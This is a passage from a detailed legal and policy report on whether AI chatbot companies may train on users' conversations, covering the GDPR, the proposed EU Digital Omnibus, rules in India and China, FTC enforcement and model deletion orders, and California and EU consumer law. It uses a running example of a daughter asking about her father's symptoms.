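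This rule may change. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed moving the part of the rule that concerns personal data into the GDPR. Consent would still generally be required, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing rule still applies.

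### India and China

Indian law depends more heavily on consent because the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of legitimate interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes the Act's rules on consent in section 6 from the "legitimate uses" in section 7. Those uses are a fixed list, with no general test that weighs a company's interests against a person's. The list includes the use of data that someone volunteers for a stated purpose, but Ruth typed her question to get an answer, and training is a different purpose.

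Under such a law, a company can train on most chats only if it has valid consent. Denis's data also becomes harder to use. A European company can argue that its interest in using his data outweighs his interest in keeping it out. In India, a company would need his consent unless its use was on the list. The Act also treats everyone under 18 as a child, for whom a parent must consent.

China came close to requiring consent for all training on chats with human-like AI. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. Providers would have needed each user's separate consent to train on their interactions (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). Existing Chinese standards let companies train on interactions by default if users can opt out, and almost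 all companies do this. Singer and Sheehan expected the regulator to soften or remove the consent requirement because of the burden on developers.

China's final rules, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, softened the consent requirement. Providers now need separate consent only to train on sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. The rules also cover fewer products. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists question-answering services and work assistants among the exclusions.

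These rules probably would not cover a chatbot that helped Ruth write to a doctor. They would cover a companion app that she talked to every night about her own insomnia, and its developer would need separate consent to train on what she disclosed about her health. It is less certain whether this restriction covers her worries about Denis, because it applies to the user's sensitive information in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Denis is not the user. China's general law on personal information may still protect him.

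Providers also need a parent's consent to process personal information about children under 14, for training or anything else. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious breaches carry fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if they harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large developer, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

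### Should companies have to ask first?

An opt-in rule keeps a company from using the chats of people who missed the notice, misunderstood it or never found the setting, whereas an opt-out rule includes them by default. People tell chatbots about illnesses and family problems to get help, and they can get it without contributing to the next model. Asking before training is also safer than offering a way out afterwards, because someone who objects later can stop further use of their chats but may not be able to remove what a model has already learned.

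Critics reply that people already face too many requests for consent. The EDPB acknowledges that this causes "click fatigue", where people stop reading the requests. A user who taps "yes" to clear the screen has made no more of a decision than one who leaves a switch on that was already on. Strict rules on consent can make this worse because they require a separate request for each purpose and a new one whenever a purpose changes.

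The EU's experience with cookies supports the complaint, but its governments disagree with the Commission about the remedy. The Commission proposed a browser signal that would let people state their choice once for many websites. The Council's negotiators removed the signal and would instead make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The wait would reduce repeated requests from each site, but not the number of sites that ask.

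Consent requests can be less frequent for chatbots than for cookies. A person may visit dozens of websites in a day but is likely to have accounts with only a few chatbots. Each company could ask about training once, at sign-up, and again only if its purposes changed. Fatigue is therefore a better argument against frequent or badly written requests than against opt-in itself. The argument is also weaker if the company treats an unanswered request as a refusal, because a tired user can then ignore it without having their data used for training.

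## Training without consent: the legitimate interest ground in Europe

Companies that by default train on Europeans' chats rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the test for this basis applies to AI models, because national regulators had no common position. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

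The EDPB does not rank any legal basis above another, so a company can rely on legitimate interest without showing that asking for consent was impractical. It must show that its use of the data passes a three-step test, and the opinion leaves regulators to decide in each case whether it does. Ruth's conversation about her father raises questions under all three steps.

### Naming the interest

An interest counts as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. One of the EDPB's examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users, so a chatbot company should meet this test easily if it explains what it is trying to improve.

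The explanation matters mainly for the later steps. "Improving our services" could justify collecting almost anything, and nobody can check whether a particular piece of data is necessary for it. If the company says it aims to give carers usable answers about safety, rather than just telling them to see a professional, a regulator can ask whether Ruth's thumbs-down and the photograph of the prescription each help with that.

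The company might also want to keep the photograph in case it ever trains a model to read prescriptions. Until it has such a project, that interest is speculative and does not qualify as legitimate.

The GDPR also lets a company count the interests of third parties. Other people with ageing parents would benefit if the chatbot handled Ruth's question better, and a developer can fairly count that benefit in its favour.

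### Whether less data would do

Necessity has two parts. The training must serve the stated interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of serving it.

A company can fail the first part of the test. For example, if Meta had justified training on heart emojis as a way to make replies more helpful, its own measurements would have been evidence against that claim.

Using Ruth's thumbs-down is easier to defend, because it shows that someone with a real decision to make found the reply useless. To learn from it, the company needs the question, the reply, the rating and probably some of the symptoms. Whether Denis should drive depends on his tremor and confusion, and a model trained without those details might learn to give everyone the same answer. But the company does not need his name, his exact age, the photograph or the letter to his doctor. The edit to that letter also needs little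 context, so a developer could keep the sentence in which "at your earliest convenience" became "this week" and discard the rest.

The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data. Developers can answer that feedback is rare, so they need a lot of traffic to find enough. This justifies searching many messages, but not keeping them all. Meta would have needed about 100 million messages to collect its heart reactions, but its million training examples contain at most 12 million messages if each turn is one message. It could have deleted at least 88 million messages without losing anything from this training set.

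It is harder to say whether a company needs the chats of people who never volunteered. Volunteers' logs and synthetic tasks can replace those chats for teaching a model some things but not others. The company therefore has to show why it needs the chats for each thing it wants the model to learn, and a general claim that more data makes better models is not enough.

### What Ruth and Denis could expect

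The last step weighs the company's interest against the rights and interests of the people in the data. Regulators may consider how sensitive the data is, how the company obtained it and what could happen to people as a result. The EDPB accepts that the effects can be good as well as bad. For example, Ruth might get a better answer next time, or the model might memorise part of her letter.

The legitimate interest ground depends heavily on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training. The relevant facts include what the company told them, their relationship with it, the nature of the service, the privacy settings on offer and whether the data was already public.

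The DPC's request distinguished first-party data from third-party data. First-party data usually means data a company collects from its own users, and third-party data means data it gets elsewhere, for instance by copying websites. Using first-party data looks easier to justify, because the company can show Ruth a notice before she types and give her a setting to change. She also knows she is talking to an AI system, and may have a rough idea that such systems learn from use.

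But she was writing in what looked like a private window, to get help with something she had perhaps told nobody else. She might also have known roughly that the product improves with use without expecting one thumbs-down to release a whole conversation for training. A line in a privacy policy would be weak evidence that she expected it.

Denis is in a worse position. His data arrives through a first-party channel, but the company can't point to any notice he received or setting he controlled. Its case for using information about his symptoms has to rest almost entirely on the value of the training and how well the company protects him.

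### Is a better product enough?

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered Facebook's practice of combining what people did on its platform with data about what they did elsewhere online. The court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could override those of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing, its impact on them and what they could reasonably expect.

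Developers can argue that their case differs from Facebook's. Ruth gave her words directly to the product that the company wants to improve, and nobody tracked her across the web to get them. She can see what she typed, and she may be able to turn training off. The CJEU was also discussing Facebook's processing specifically, and it left the final assessment to a German court.

Parts of the comparison also count against the developers. A conversation about a parent's decline reveals more than most browsing records do, and Ruth will never see what the model learned from it. The judgment doesn't forbid training on chats, but it makes product improvement risky as a company's only argument. The company would also need evidence about the scale of its training, the effect on users and what those users understood.

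If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add mitigating measures, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Keeping chats secure doesn't count, because every controller must do that. The measures must also suit the particular model and its use, so the EDPB won't name a set that always suffices.

For Ruth's conversation, the company could drop the photograph, replace Denis's name and age, and wait a few weeks before training to give her time to change her mind. It could use the edited conversation only to train a reward model, so that the chat model is never trained to reproduce her words. With those limits, the company could reasonably argue that using her rating passes the balancing test. Training the chat model to imitate her letter, including Denis's name and tremor, would be much harder to defend, since the company could train the same tone with an invented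 letter.

### The right to object

Someone whose data a company uses under legitimate interest can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The right also covers processing for tasks in the public interest, but not processing based on consent or contract. The objection must rest on the person's particular situation. For example, a user could write that a conversation concerns her father's illness and that he would be distressed to learn it was used for training.

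The company must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. While it decides, she can ask it to restrict its use of the data. If it has no overriding grounds, she can have the data erased.

A chatbot company would have difficulty showing compelling grounds. Losing one conversation from a very large training set makes almost no difference to the model, so the company can hardly claim to need Ruth's chat in particular. Training would be threatened only if a great many people objected, and even then each person would be entitled to an answer based on their own circumstances.

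Many chatbots also let users switch off training on their conversations. If the switch works without the user giving a reason, it offers more than the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, so a company can plausibly present it as a mitigating measure. It doesn't replace that right, because a user might leave training on in general but object to the use of one conversation. The company must also tell users about the right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them, so a mention halfway down a privacy policy isn't enough.

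An objection is most useful before training. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right becomes largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model. That is a fair criticism of a company that trains first and tells people afterwards, but an objection can still protect stored chats that the company has not yet used, and can still keep data out of later training runs. Denis has the same right as his daughter, but he would have to learn of the conversation from her. Because he has no account, the company would then have to find him in messages that may call him only "Dad".

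### Chats collected for another purpose

The GDPR also restricts what a company may do with data it collected for another purpose. The company stored Ruth's question to answer her and keep her chat history. If it decides a year later to train on old chats, it needs to consider Article 6(4), which sets out how to judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

The factors are the link between the two purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the person, the nature of the data, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation. Answering questions is more closely linked to learning to answer them better than to selling advertising. The other factors are less favourable, because Ruth's chat was private, it contains health data, and she cannot fully reverse the consequences.

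A company can avoid much of this argument by telling people from the start that it collects chats both to answer them and to train models. Training is then one of the original purposes, though it still has to pass the three-step test. The compatibility rule therefore matters most for chats from before the company changed its policy. It also matters when a company buys a smaller service and wants to apply its own methods to conversations that began under different promises.

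Compatibility is a separate question from the legal basis for the original use. A company that needed Ruth's message to perform its contract with her can't rely on that contract to justify training merely because it already has the message.

### The obstacle of health data

A company that passes every test so far still needs an exception to Article 9's ban on using special category data before it can train on Denis's symptoms. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions.

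One exception is explicit consent, which Denis hasn't given. Another covers data that a person has manifestly made public. That might include a politician's posts about an operation, but not what a daughter typed in a private chat. On a strict reading, the company is not allowed to train on the symptoms at all.

Developers can respond that they aren't looking for health data and that some is bound to turn up in any large collection of conversations. They can filter it, but a filter that searches for diagnoses will miss a description like "loses his way mid-sentence", and a broad one will remove a great deal of harmless text. Filtering also conflicts with the argument that the data is necessary for training, because the symptoms that Article 9 protects most strictly are what make Ruth's complaint about the driving advice useful. A model trained on filtered data would learn least about the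 conversations in which bad advice can do the most harm.

This is why the EU's proposed reform deals with sensitive data separately from legitimate interest. Until the reform passes, a company that trains on unfiltered chats takes a legal risk that even a careful balancing of interests under Article 6 cannot remove.

### What regulators and courts have done

Italy has come closest to testing the use of chats for training. In 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

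In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Garante found that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models and that its privacy policy was inadequate. It also found that OpenAI had failed to verify users' ages, to report a data breach and to run a campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. The finding on training covered ChatGPT's models in general and was not specific to interaction logs.

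The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, solely on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main European establishment in one country answers to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company in February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian proceedings began and nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then, and it sent the DPC only the documents on continuing ones. The court ruled that the Garante should have transferred the entire case because it had not yet made a final decision when OpenAI gained its Irish establishment.

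The court decided the case on one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it is unknown whether the finding on training would have survived. ADVANT Nctm wrote in June 2026 that the DPC would presumably take up the allegations. As of March, the Cross-Border Data Forum counted no other final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, although several countries had opened investigations in 2023.

The DPC has so far got results by putting pressure on companies. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, de-identified data and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the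 next month.

These actions changed what the companies did, but neither produced a judgment on legitimate interest. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne did address it in May 2025, in urgent proceedings about Meta's training on adults' public posts. After a summary examination, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and refused a consumer organisation's request to halt the training.

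The Cologne decision gives a chatbot company only limited support. Someone who posts publicly has chosen to let strangers read the text, and the EDPB treats that as relevant to what they can expect. Ruth made no such choice. Training should surprise her less in one respect, because she is using a language model, whereas someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 could not have foreseen one. But a ruling on public posts does not establish that a company may train on private conversations. The Irish cases also concern public posts, so private conversations, the most intimate source of training data, have the least case law.

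### The proposed rule for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle part of the dispute. Its Digital Omnibus would add Article 88c, which would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models.

National governments first rejected the article. In their second draft, in April 2026, they explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EU's two data protection bodies had been more favourable in February, provided that lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI without the article. A planned agreement in June fell through after eight countries led by Germany asked for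 more time, according to the Czech technology association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* page.

Ireland then took over the Council's presidency and brought the article back in a compromise of 3 September (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). Ambassadors considered a version on 7 October but did not adopt it. Two weeks later they agreed on a revised text, with the article now numbered 88bis.

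According to Cornelißen, a company may process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis. A narrow exception for special category data covers data that ends up in a training set incidentally, but not data that a company collects on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

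The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the agreement a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group's *AI* (2026) argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, even for old chats and for people who were never customers. It dismisses the safeguards as references to existing duties.

Whether noyb is right about the override depends on how courts would read the article's reference to Article 6(1)(f). If the article only confirms that developing AI is a legitimate interest, it changes little, because the EDPB already accepts that. Companies would still have to meet the necessity and balancing tests, which is how Cornelißen reads the text. But a judge might conclude that lawmakers had already weighed the interests and found in favour of AI. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *The Digital Omnibus*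 that a specific rule could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. That would matter in close cases like Ruth's, where the company's argument depends on details that a regulator would otherwise make it prove.

For training, noyb is mostly right about the safeguards. People can already object when a company relies on legitimate interest, so repeating that right gives Ruth nothing new. Extending it to every legal basis would add protection for other uses of data. For example, OpenAI bases personalisation partly on contract, and Article 21 does not currently let people object to processing on that basis.

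ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from Europe's teaching unions, complained that a leaked September text dropped the Commission's protections on minimisation, transparency and the right to object, along with an exclusion for children. The October agreement restored a reference to the right to object. The general balancing test still gives particular weight to children's interests, but the unions consider that too vague to protect pupils whose schools use commercial software.

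The sensitive-data exception could make more practical difference to chatbot companies than the rule on legitimate interest, because it would give them their first answer to the problem of Denis's symptoms. That answer depends on the word "incidentally". A company that trains on all kinds of chats could say that health data was a by-product, but one that sets out to improve its medical advice would struggle to say so, since it wants the conversations about symptoms. The three-step test adds to the difficulty because it requires a company to describe its interest precisely, and a precisely described interest in better health answers weakens the claim that the health data was collected by accident.

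An earlier draft, from the Cypriot presidency in the first half of 2026, went further by excluding data collected through prompts from the exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If the final law included that limit, the existing prohibition would still cover Ruth's messages, but a company could keep stray health data from web pages.

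Supporters say the reform would make the law clearer and cheaper to follow. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation, while the foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said it would maintain high privacy standards (both quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The argument about clarity has some merit, because companies already train under legitimate interest, and an unsettled rule is a greater risk to a small developer than to a company that can afford years of litigation. noyb replies that most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to benefit, so the main winners would be the American companies that already hold people's records. This reply is particularly persuasive for interaction logs, because a clearer legal basis doesn't give a new company any chats to train on.

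Accounts conflict on how Germany voted. noyb says Germany supported the text, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more specific and explains the objections, including the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookies. Cornelißen adds that Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. None of these is an objection to AI training, so Germany may have opposed the package while accepting Article 88bis.

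The European Parliament must adopt its own position, due in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the governments. Its political groups were far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Rijo reports that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, including 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that noyb rated as weakening privacy.

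## Consumer protection law on defaults, changed terms and unlawfully trained models

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's three-step test, so an American company usually doesn't have to justify training on its users' chats before it starts. But it can still break consumer protection law if it misleads people about the training or treats them unfairly. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it.

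The two approaches can lead to different results for the same chat. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis to train on Denis's symptoms, however well it describes the training. Under Section 5, a clear and accurate description removes most of the legal risk, as long as it is easy to find and kept up to date.

### Deception and unfairness

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it affects what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

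Officials disagree about how often privacy is material. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau but was giving personal views, argued that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" because people choose many products on price and function. Mufarrige made an exception for products that advertise privacy as a core attribute. By that reasoning, a chatbot with a "private chat" button takes a greater risk than one with a vague sentence deep in its privacy policy. But the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception presumes that express claims are material, so "we do not train on your chats" should count as material wherever it appears.

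Even without a false statement, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. For training on chats, substantial injury is the difficult part to prove. If Ruth's edit helps to train a reward model, she loses no money and may never notice. The case would be stronger if the chatbot later repeated her father's name and symptoms to a stranger.

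In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had used customers' video recordings to train algorithms without their consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Footage from inside a home is about as private as Ruth's conversation, so the case is a useful precedent, although a settlement doesn't bind the courts.

### A broken promise

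If a chatbot company says it won't train on chats and then does, the deception is straightforward. The dating site OkCupid did something similar with photographs. Its privacy policy promised not to share personal information except in listed circumstances or after offering an opt-out, but in 2014 OkCupid gave another company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, without restricting their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in the recipient, but the two companies had no business relationship. The FTC also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of concealing the transfer for years, and settled the case in March 2026.

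The FTC has warned companies that sell access to language models that it could act against them for breaking promises not to train on customer data. Existing laws have no exemption for AI, the agency said in a post described in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

### New terms for old chats

A company may also change its terms before using data in a way they had ruled out. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024) warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. The FTC cited a 2004 case in which the educational publisher Gateway Learning had changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data. It also cited a 2023 case in which a genetic testing company had widened the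 range of third parties with which it could share data it already held.

Suppose Ruth asks about her father in March, when the company's policy rules out training. In June the company announces that it will train on all chats, including old ones. A prominent notice lets her decide what to type in July, but she can't withhold what she already typed in March. The injury is therefore hard for her to avoid, and the company got the chat through a promise it no longer keeps. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) reads the FTC's position as requiring affirmative consent for material retroactive changes. Failing to get that consent is unfair, and failing to give a promised notice is deceptive.

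This protects only people who received a promise. If the terms allowed training from the day Ruth opened her account, the company has no promise to break.

The FTC appears to stand by the core of the warning. In March 2025, the agency deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most of them published under its previous chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo. The 2024 warning, also from her tenure, was still on the site on 30 May 2026. The OkCupid case is better evidence, because the current leadership brought it and it applies the same principle, that a company must keep the privacy promises under which it collected data.

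The agency's support for the unfairness theory is less certain. In December 2025 it cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could have used to produce fake reviews. Mufarrige said that, in its unfairness claim, the agency had not shown that injury was likely and had ignored the benefits of AI. A company that quietly trained on old chats could make both arguments, so the FTC would probably rely on the broken promise.

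### A setting that people miss

Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (September 2026) that most major chatbots still trained on consumers' conversations by default. Section 5 has no equivalent of the Planet49 ruling on pre-ticked boxes, so a default-on setting is probably lawful if the company explains it clearly and people can find it.

A pop-up with a large "Accept" button for new terms, and a small training switch already turned on beneath it, is riskier. A reasonable person could press the button and close the window without realising that it offered a choice about training. If the company then said that its users had chosen to help improve the model, it would be making a false claim about consent. The FTC has penalised such claims. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case against three companies that marketed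 "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. The companies falsely claimed that those people had opted in. The service actually resold email lists and did not listen to anybody. The companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

A setting can also be deceptive because it doesn't do what its label says. The OkCupid settlement bars the company from misrepresenting how its privacy controls work. If a chatbot company offered a switch marked "don't use my chats for training" but still trained on any chat the user rated, it would need to say so near the switch. A sentence on a separate help page might not be enough.

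The FTC took a similar view of hidden disclosures in a policy statement, mainly about accuracy, that it proposed in July 2026. According to DiResta, the agency believes that a company may deceive consumers if it makes a model pursue undisclosed objectives that conflict with their reasonable expectations, and that burying a disclosure in the terms of service doesn't fix this. That could affect training on user feedback, because a company that rewarded its chatbot for pleasing people, knowing that this made its answers less accurate, might have to tell users. The FTC had a different target, since it used its announcement to criticise state laws, such as Colorado's, that it thinks could force companies to alter their models' output.

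### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. An order to stop obtaining data unlawfully would still let the company keep the model it had trained on that data. The agency therefore obtained model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy such a model, in several settlements between 2021 and 2023.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
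|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, photo storage (2021) | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without express consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo, weight loss app (2022) | They collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
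| Rite Aid, pharmacies (2023) | Its face recognition led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting | The images and any algorithms or other products built with them |
| Amazon, Alexa voice assistant (2023) | It kept children's voice recordings and ignored deletion requests | Inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, but no existing model |

The Everalbum case is the closest to a dispute over a default training setting. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. It was already on for most users, who couldn't turn it off until April 2019. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion of the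 models an "important course correction".

The Kurbo case rested on a more specific law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before an online service for children collects data from anyone under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged children to claim they were older. The companies paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy every model developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected mainly to the harm the company's face recognition system did in its shops, rather than to training without consent. It banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

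Alexa's recordings are the closest of the four to chatbot logs, since they capture what people said to an assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used unlawfully kept recordings to improve Alexa, and the company agreed to pay $25 million. It also agreed not to use recordings covered by deletion requests to create or improve any product. But it did not have to destroy the models it had already improved.

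No large language model developer had received a model deletion order by the time King and colleagues published their 2025 study. The earlier cases suggest why. The companies in those cases had broken a specific promise, violated a children's privacy law or harmed people directly, whereas the main chatbot developers say in their policies that they train on chats. All four cases also ended in settlements. A photo app might agree to give up a face recognition model, but a chatbot developer would be more likely to fight in court, because it would have much more to lose if "in whole or in part" meant destroying its main chatbot over one batch of conversations.

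It is also unclear how far such an order would reach. If a company had used Ruth's edit only to train a reward model, the FTC could order it to delete that model. The chat model was never trained on her words, but its training used the reward model's scores, so a strict order might cover it too.

Children's chats are the most likely basis for a first order. King and colleagues found that four of the six developers they studied appeared to train on them. That doesn't establish a violation, because many of those children may be over 13 and the Act doesn't cover every service a child might use. But a developer that knowingly trained on younger children's chats without parental consent would be in much the same position as Kurbo.

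The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) notes that OkCupid did not have to delete or pay anything, and that Disney's $10 million settlement over children's privacy also involved no deletion. DiResta's August 2026 survey of the agency's AI cases includes no order requiring a language model developer to delete a model.

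Clarifai, which received OkCupid's photos, said in April 2026 that it had deleted them and the face recognition models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC, although the agency had not accused it of wrongdoing. Some Democrats had complained that the settlement was too weak, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Publicity can evidently lead to deletion without an order, but this deletion came more than eleven years after OkCupid handed over the photos.

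### What Californians can demand

Twenty states have general privacy laws, and King and colleagues consider California's the strongest. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can find out what personal information a company holds about them, correct or delete it, limit the use of sensitive data, and opt out of having their information sold or shared. A company may not treat them worse for using these rights.

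The opt-out generally doesn't cover training. A company "sells" data when it gives a third party access for money or something else of value, and "shares" data when it gives a third party access for advertising based on people's activity across different services. A chatbot company that trains its own model on its own users' chats does neither, but it would have to offer the opt-out if it licensed the chats to another developer. California's privacy agency enforces the opt-out requirement when companies disclose data to third parties. FedEx, for example, agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it had passed website visitors' data to advertisers without telling them or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

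Even if Ruth lived in Sacramento and had asked about her own migraines, the right to limit the use of sensitive data might not help her. Health information counts as sensitive, but the Act still lets a company use it to improve its own service. The right also doesn't apply to data that the company collects without aiming to infer characteristics about the person. A developer could argue that it wanted to improve its answers about migraines and wasn't trying to infer anything about Ruth.

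Deletion is more useful to her, at least for chats that the company hasn't yet used. It does less for Denis, even if he lives in California too, because the right covers data that a company collected from the person making the request, and this company collected the information about his symptoms from his daughter.

California also restricts new uses of old data. A company's use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the original context. Regulators could therefore argue against training on chats from before a policy change, even if the company never made an express promise. Users can't sue on this ground themselves, because the Act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

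### Private lawsuits

People who want to sue over training therefore have to use other laws. In January 2025 a paying LinkedIn customer brought *De La Torre v. LinkedIn*, which alleged that the company had disclosed private messages to others for AI training. The suspicion arose partly from a new data-sharing setting and a later change to LinkedIn's privacy policy. The customer dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn showed the customer's lawyers evidence that it had not used private messages for training. Because users can't see what is in a training set, a quiet change to the terms can provoke a lawsuit even when the company has not misused their messages.

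*Ambriz v. Google* got further, and in February 2025 a federal judge let it proceed. The plaintiffs had phoned companies such as Verizon, whose customer service lines used Google's AI software, and they sued Google under California's wiretapping law. Google argued that it only supplied a tool. The judge ruled that, at that stage, it was enough that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so thousands of calls could lead to millions of dollars in damages.

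That argument is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot conversation. The callers thought they were talking to Verizon, whereas someone who opens Gemini knows the message is going to Google. The argument would fit better if a bank or a clinic put another company's chatbot on its website and that company could train on what customers typed.

### European consumer law

In the EU, consumer law applies alongside the GDPR. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. As with Section 5, a misleading practice can be unlawful even if the company had a valid legal basis for using the data. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook under these rules for encouraging people to sign up for a "free" service without adequately telling them that it would use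 their data commercially. A chatbot company that advertised a free product and mentioned training only in its privacy policy would face a similar objection.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that let a company change the contract on its own without a valid reason stated in the contract, so "we may update these terms at any time" would be a weak basis for training on Ruth's old chats.

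Ruth pays nothing for her account, but she has some contractual protection because the company trains on her data. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers free services whose users provide personal data, unless the company uses the data only to deliver the service or to comply with the law. A company that also trains on the data falls outside that exception. If it later makes a change to the service that harms her more than slightly, she can generally end the contract without charge. Ending the contract doesn't remove her letter from a training set.

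Few people would go to court over one conversation, but consumer organisations can bring cases under these laws on behalf of many people, as a German federation did in Planet49.

### Combining data across services

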